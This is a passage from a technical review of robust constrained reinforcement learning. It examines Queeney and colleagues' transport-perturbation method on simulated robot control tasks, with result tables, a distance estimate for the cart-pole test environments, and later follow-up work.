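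The budget is an average over the replay buffer, so the two networks can allocate it to different transitions. If the cost network uses more than its share at a transition and the reward network uses less, their implied radii differ there, and the two worst cases do not come from the same rectangular uncertainty set.

Queeney and colleagues note that a network that exceeds its perturbation budget only adds robustness. Underestimating the worst case matters more for safety. A perturbation network has two layers of 64 units and is trained with gradients, so it may miss the worst displacement and make the cost estimate too low. Even a perfect network would move each next state to a single destination, so it can be weaker than the full adversary, as the split-mass example showed.

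The experiments update the policy with Constraint-Rectified Policy Optimization, an existing safe learning method. If the estimated cost for the current batch is within the limit, the method takes a step towards higher reward. Otherwise, it takes a step towards lower cost. Perturbed targets raise the cost estimate, so the method switches to reducing cost earlier. For example, if the limit is 100, an agent with an ordinary estimate of 95 keeps pursuing reward, while one with a robust estimate of 105 reduces its cost.

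### The experiment

Queeney and colleagues trained policies on five tasks from the Real-World RL Suite, a set of simulated control problems with safety constraints. They then tested each policy in environments with one altered body parameter:

| Robot | Tasks | A step is unsafe if | Altered parameter | Training value | Test range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | Swing-up | the cart leaves a set range | Pole length | 1.00 | 0.75 to 1.25 |
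| Walker | Walk, run | a joint turns too fast | Torso length | 0.30 | 0.10 to 0.50 |
| Quadruped | Walk, run | a joint angle leaves its range | Torso density | 1,000 | 500 to 1,500 |

Each run lasts 1,000 steps, with a cost of 0 or 1 per step and a limit of 100 on the total, so the robot may be unsafe in up to a tenth of its steps. The limit must apply to the undiscounted total, because the discounted total in the robust problem can never exceed 100 at $\gamma=0.99$. If unsafe steps were spread evenly, the equivalent limit on the discounted total would be about 10. The tests therefore measure a slightly different quantity from the one that the robust Bellman operator bounds.

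Each method trained five policies per task, one per random seed, for one million steps each. For evaluation, each policy was run ten times in each test environment. The next table gives the share of cases in which a policy met the limit, and the average reward and cost relative to standard safe learning.

| Method | Limit met | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safe learning | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
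| Transport perturbations | 87% | 1.06 | 0.34 |
| Action adversary, 10% of steps | 88% | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| Action adversary, 5% of steps | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |
| Domain randomisation, tested parameter | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Domain randomisation, other parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |

Standard safe learning met the safety limit 97 per cent of the time during training in the nominal environment but in only about half of the test cases, so safety in the simulator did not reliably carry over to a different body. Transport perturbations cut the violation rate from 49 to 13 per cent and slightly raised reward across the test environments. In the nominal environment, reward fell on most tasks.

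### What the baselines needed

The best competing method on safety was the action adversary of Tessler and colleagues, here trained to maximise cost. When the adversary replaced the agent's action in 10 per cent of training steps, the resulting policies met the limit as often as those trained with transport perturbations, and the paper found no statistically significant difference in safety or cost. Their reward was significantly lower, at 0.95 against 1.06. When the adversary replaced the action in 5 per cent of steps, the policies matched the reward of those trained with transport perturbations but were safe less often.

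The averages don't show that the action adversary did better on the two quadruped tasks, where it brought the test cost close to zero, while transport perturbations did better on the other three. But on the quadruped, the action adversary caused the highest training cost of any method, because its actions were actually carried out. Transport perturbations had the lowest training cost. This is probably the clearest practical advantage in the experiment for a robot that learns in the real world.

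Domain randomisation needs a simulator with adjustable parameters and a correct guess about which ones will change. The version in the table trained on the middle half of the test range and earned the highest reward. Its policies were often unsafe outside that half, because training on the average environment gives little weight to rare bad ones. When it varied the pole's mass or the contact friction instead of the parameter used in the tests, it was barely safer than standard learning, but on the cart-pole it violated the limit more often than standard learning did.

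Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty, an earlier method by Queeney and Benosman, puts a probability distribution over transition kernels and gives the worse ones more weight, without considering only the worst case. Like transport perturbations, it needs only ordinary training data. It earned about the same reward as transport perturbations but was safe less often on four of the five tasks.

The paper uses a paired t-test to mark differences as significant but does not state what the pairs are. If they are single policies in single test environments, they are not independent, because each method has only 25 trained policies and each is tested in many environments. The gap between 51 and 87 per cent is large enough to be convincing despite this problem, but the gap between 80 and 87 per cent may not be.

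### A different safe learner and a single radius

In the appendix, Queeney and colleagues replace the switching rule with a Lagrangian method, which subtracts the cost from the reward at a slowly changing price. This separates the effect of the perturbations from that of the safe learning method:

| Safe learning method | Perturbations | Safe during training | Limit met in tests | Reward | Cost |
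|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching | No | 97% | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Switching | Yes | 98% | 87% | 1.06 | 0.34 |
| Lagrangian | No | 85% | 62% | 1.02 | 0.83 |
| Lagrangian | Yes | 91% | 92% | 1.05 | 0.25 |

The perturbations added 36 percentage points with one method and 30 with the other, so the gain did not depend on the switching rule. The Lagrangian policies were safer in the tests but less safe during training, and Queeney and colleagues suggest that the extra unsafe exploration may explain why they did better later. Most of the difference between the two methods came from the walking quadruped task.

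All these runs use a radius of 2 per cent. The paper has no results for 1 or 5 per cent, so it does not show how safety and reward change with the radius, or whether 2 per cent was a lucky choice. In discussing its limitations, the paper says that the designer has to choose the ground cost and radius well.

### How far the test environments lie from the nominal one

A robustness guarantee covers only the kernels in the uncertainty set. Queeney and colleagues do not report the transport distance of any test environment, but it can be roughly estimated for the cart-pole.

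Hold the cart fixed and treat the pole as a uniform rod of length $\ell$, tilted by an angle $\theta$ from upright. Gravity gives it an angular acceleration of

$$\frac{3g}{2\ell}\sin\theta,$$

and the pole's mass cancels. A pole 25 per cent longer has 1/1.25 = 0.8 times the acceleration, so gravity's part of the change in angular velocity is 20 per cent smaller in each step. Suppose the state has five coordinates (the cart's position and velocity, the sine and cosine of the angle, and the angular velocity) and only the angular velocity is affected. The root-mean-square relative change is then

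$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2^2}{5}}\approx 0.089,$$

or about 9 per cent, against a radius of 2 per cent. In squared terms, which are the units of the transport cost, it is 20 times the budget. For a pole 25 per cent shorter, the acceleration rises by a third, the root-mean-square change is about 15 per cent, and the transport cost is 56 times the budget.

By the same estimate, the 4 per cent cap on each coordinate limits the perturbation networks to imitating poles between about 0.96 and 1.04 times the nominal length, roughly a sixth of the test range. The other robots' parameters change even more, by up to 67 per cent for the walker's torso length and 50 per cent for the quadruped's torso density, although the effect on each coordinate is harder to estimate.

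This is a simplification because a free cart reacts to the pole, the motor also changes the angular velocity, and the percentage cost depends on how much each coordinate changes in that step. None of these effects is likely to make up a factor of 20 throughout a run, so most of the altered cart-poles probably lie well outside the set.

### The guarantee and the observed robustness

The guarantee and the 87 per cent are therefore different kinds of result. The guarantee applies only to a policy whose exact worst-case cost is within the limit. It would cover a trained policy only if the cost critic were accurate and the perturbation network found the worst displacement at every state and action. The experiment does not check either condition, nor does it compare the cost critic's worst-case estimate with the costs in environments selected from inside the set.

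The experiment shows that training against small displacements helped with much larger changes of a kind the adversary was not built to imitate. This is a useful empirical finding, but it covers only five tasks and gives no reason to expect 87 per cent on another task.

One plausible explanation is that a pessimistic cost estimate makes the policy keep a margin below the limit, which helps against many kinds of change. Consistent with this, the policies' training costs were well below the limit even in the unaltered environment. But a designer could also create a margin by training a standard safe learning method with a limit of 50 instead of 100, and the paper doesn't test this. Transport perturbations should do better than a lower limit if they make the policy cautious mainly in states where a small displacement raises the cost. If a lower limit worked equally well, the transport distance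 would be contributing little.

The constraint is also weaker than the word "safe" suggests, because it only limits the expected number of unsafe steps to 100 per run. Queeney and colleagues acknowledge that critical applications may need the agent to avoid unsafe states entirely, and they suggest combining their method with techniques from control theory that do this. They do not address how to explore safely during training.

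### Later work

The five-task experiment appears to have no independent replication. The closest follow-up, *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2026), uses the same kind of uncertainty set with plain Euclidean distance as the ground cost, and applies it after training instead of during it.

The agent has already learned a policy, a value function and several neural networks that predict the next state. At each step of deployment, a planner uses these networks to simulate sequences of actions. After every predicted step, one to three gradient steps move the predicted state to a nearby one with a lower value, and a hard limit on how far it can move keeps it inside the transport set. The planner then picks the action that does best under these pessimistic predictions. No network needs retraining, so the designer can choose the set's radius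 after training.

Herremans and colleagues tested this on Hopper, with changes in torso mass and friction, and on Reacher, a simulated arm, with changes in damping and gear ratio. They trained with five seeds and evaluated each policy over 20 episodes per setting. In every test, the changes reduced returns less than they did for the unmodified agent. On Hopper, planning without the adversary often brought no gain, so the improvement there came from the displaced states. On Reacher, planning alone helped considerably.

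The planner also has to avoid states where the learned model is unreliable, and the model is more likely to be unreliable at displaced states. The planner cuts a rollout short when the networks' predictions of the next state differ too much. Without this rule, the robust planner did worse on Reacher than the agent it was meant to improve.

This experiment varies the radius, unlike the 2024 one. On Hopper with altered torso mass, settings of 0.045, 0.06 and 0.075 all worked well, and 0.12 was worse. The paper is unclear about what these numbers measure, because its formulas limit the displacement to $r^2$ while the reported settings are values of $r$. A setting of 0.06 could therefore limit the displacement to 0.06 or to 0.0036.

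The results do not carry over directly to safe learning. The problem setting has no cost or constraint, and the comparison omits the perturbation-network algorithm. The adversary also lowers the ordinary value function, because obtaining the robust one requires further training. For predictions of more than one step, the calculation no longer corresponds to a robust Bellman update, and Herremans and colleagues acknowledge having no formal guarantee.

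Other research on robust constrained problems has mostly been theoretical. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) allows several constraints, each with its own worst-case kernel, and avoids the duality argument that required Zhang and colleagues to use mixtures of policies. *Optimal Transport-Guided Safety in Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites the perturbation paper but instead uses transport to make value learning risk-averse. It reports more robust performance than standard temporal-difference methods when rewards, transitions or states are uncertain.

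These methods are hard to compare because they use different tasks, constraints and uncertainty sets. Zhu and colleagues largely left performance comparisons out of their survey, since such results depend heavily on the environment and experimental setting.

*Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025) covers Wasserstein, contamination and total variation uncertainty sets for long-run average costs. Like Xu and colleagues' analysis of average rewards, it assumes that the agent can reach every state from every other. A robot that cannot get up after falling violates this assumption.
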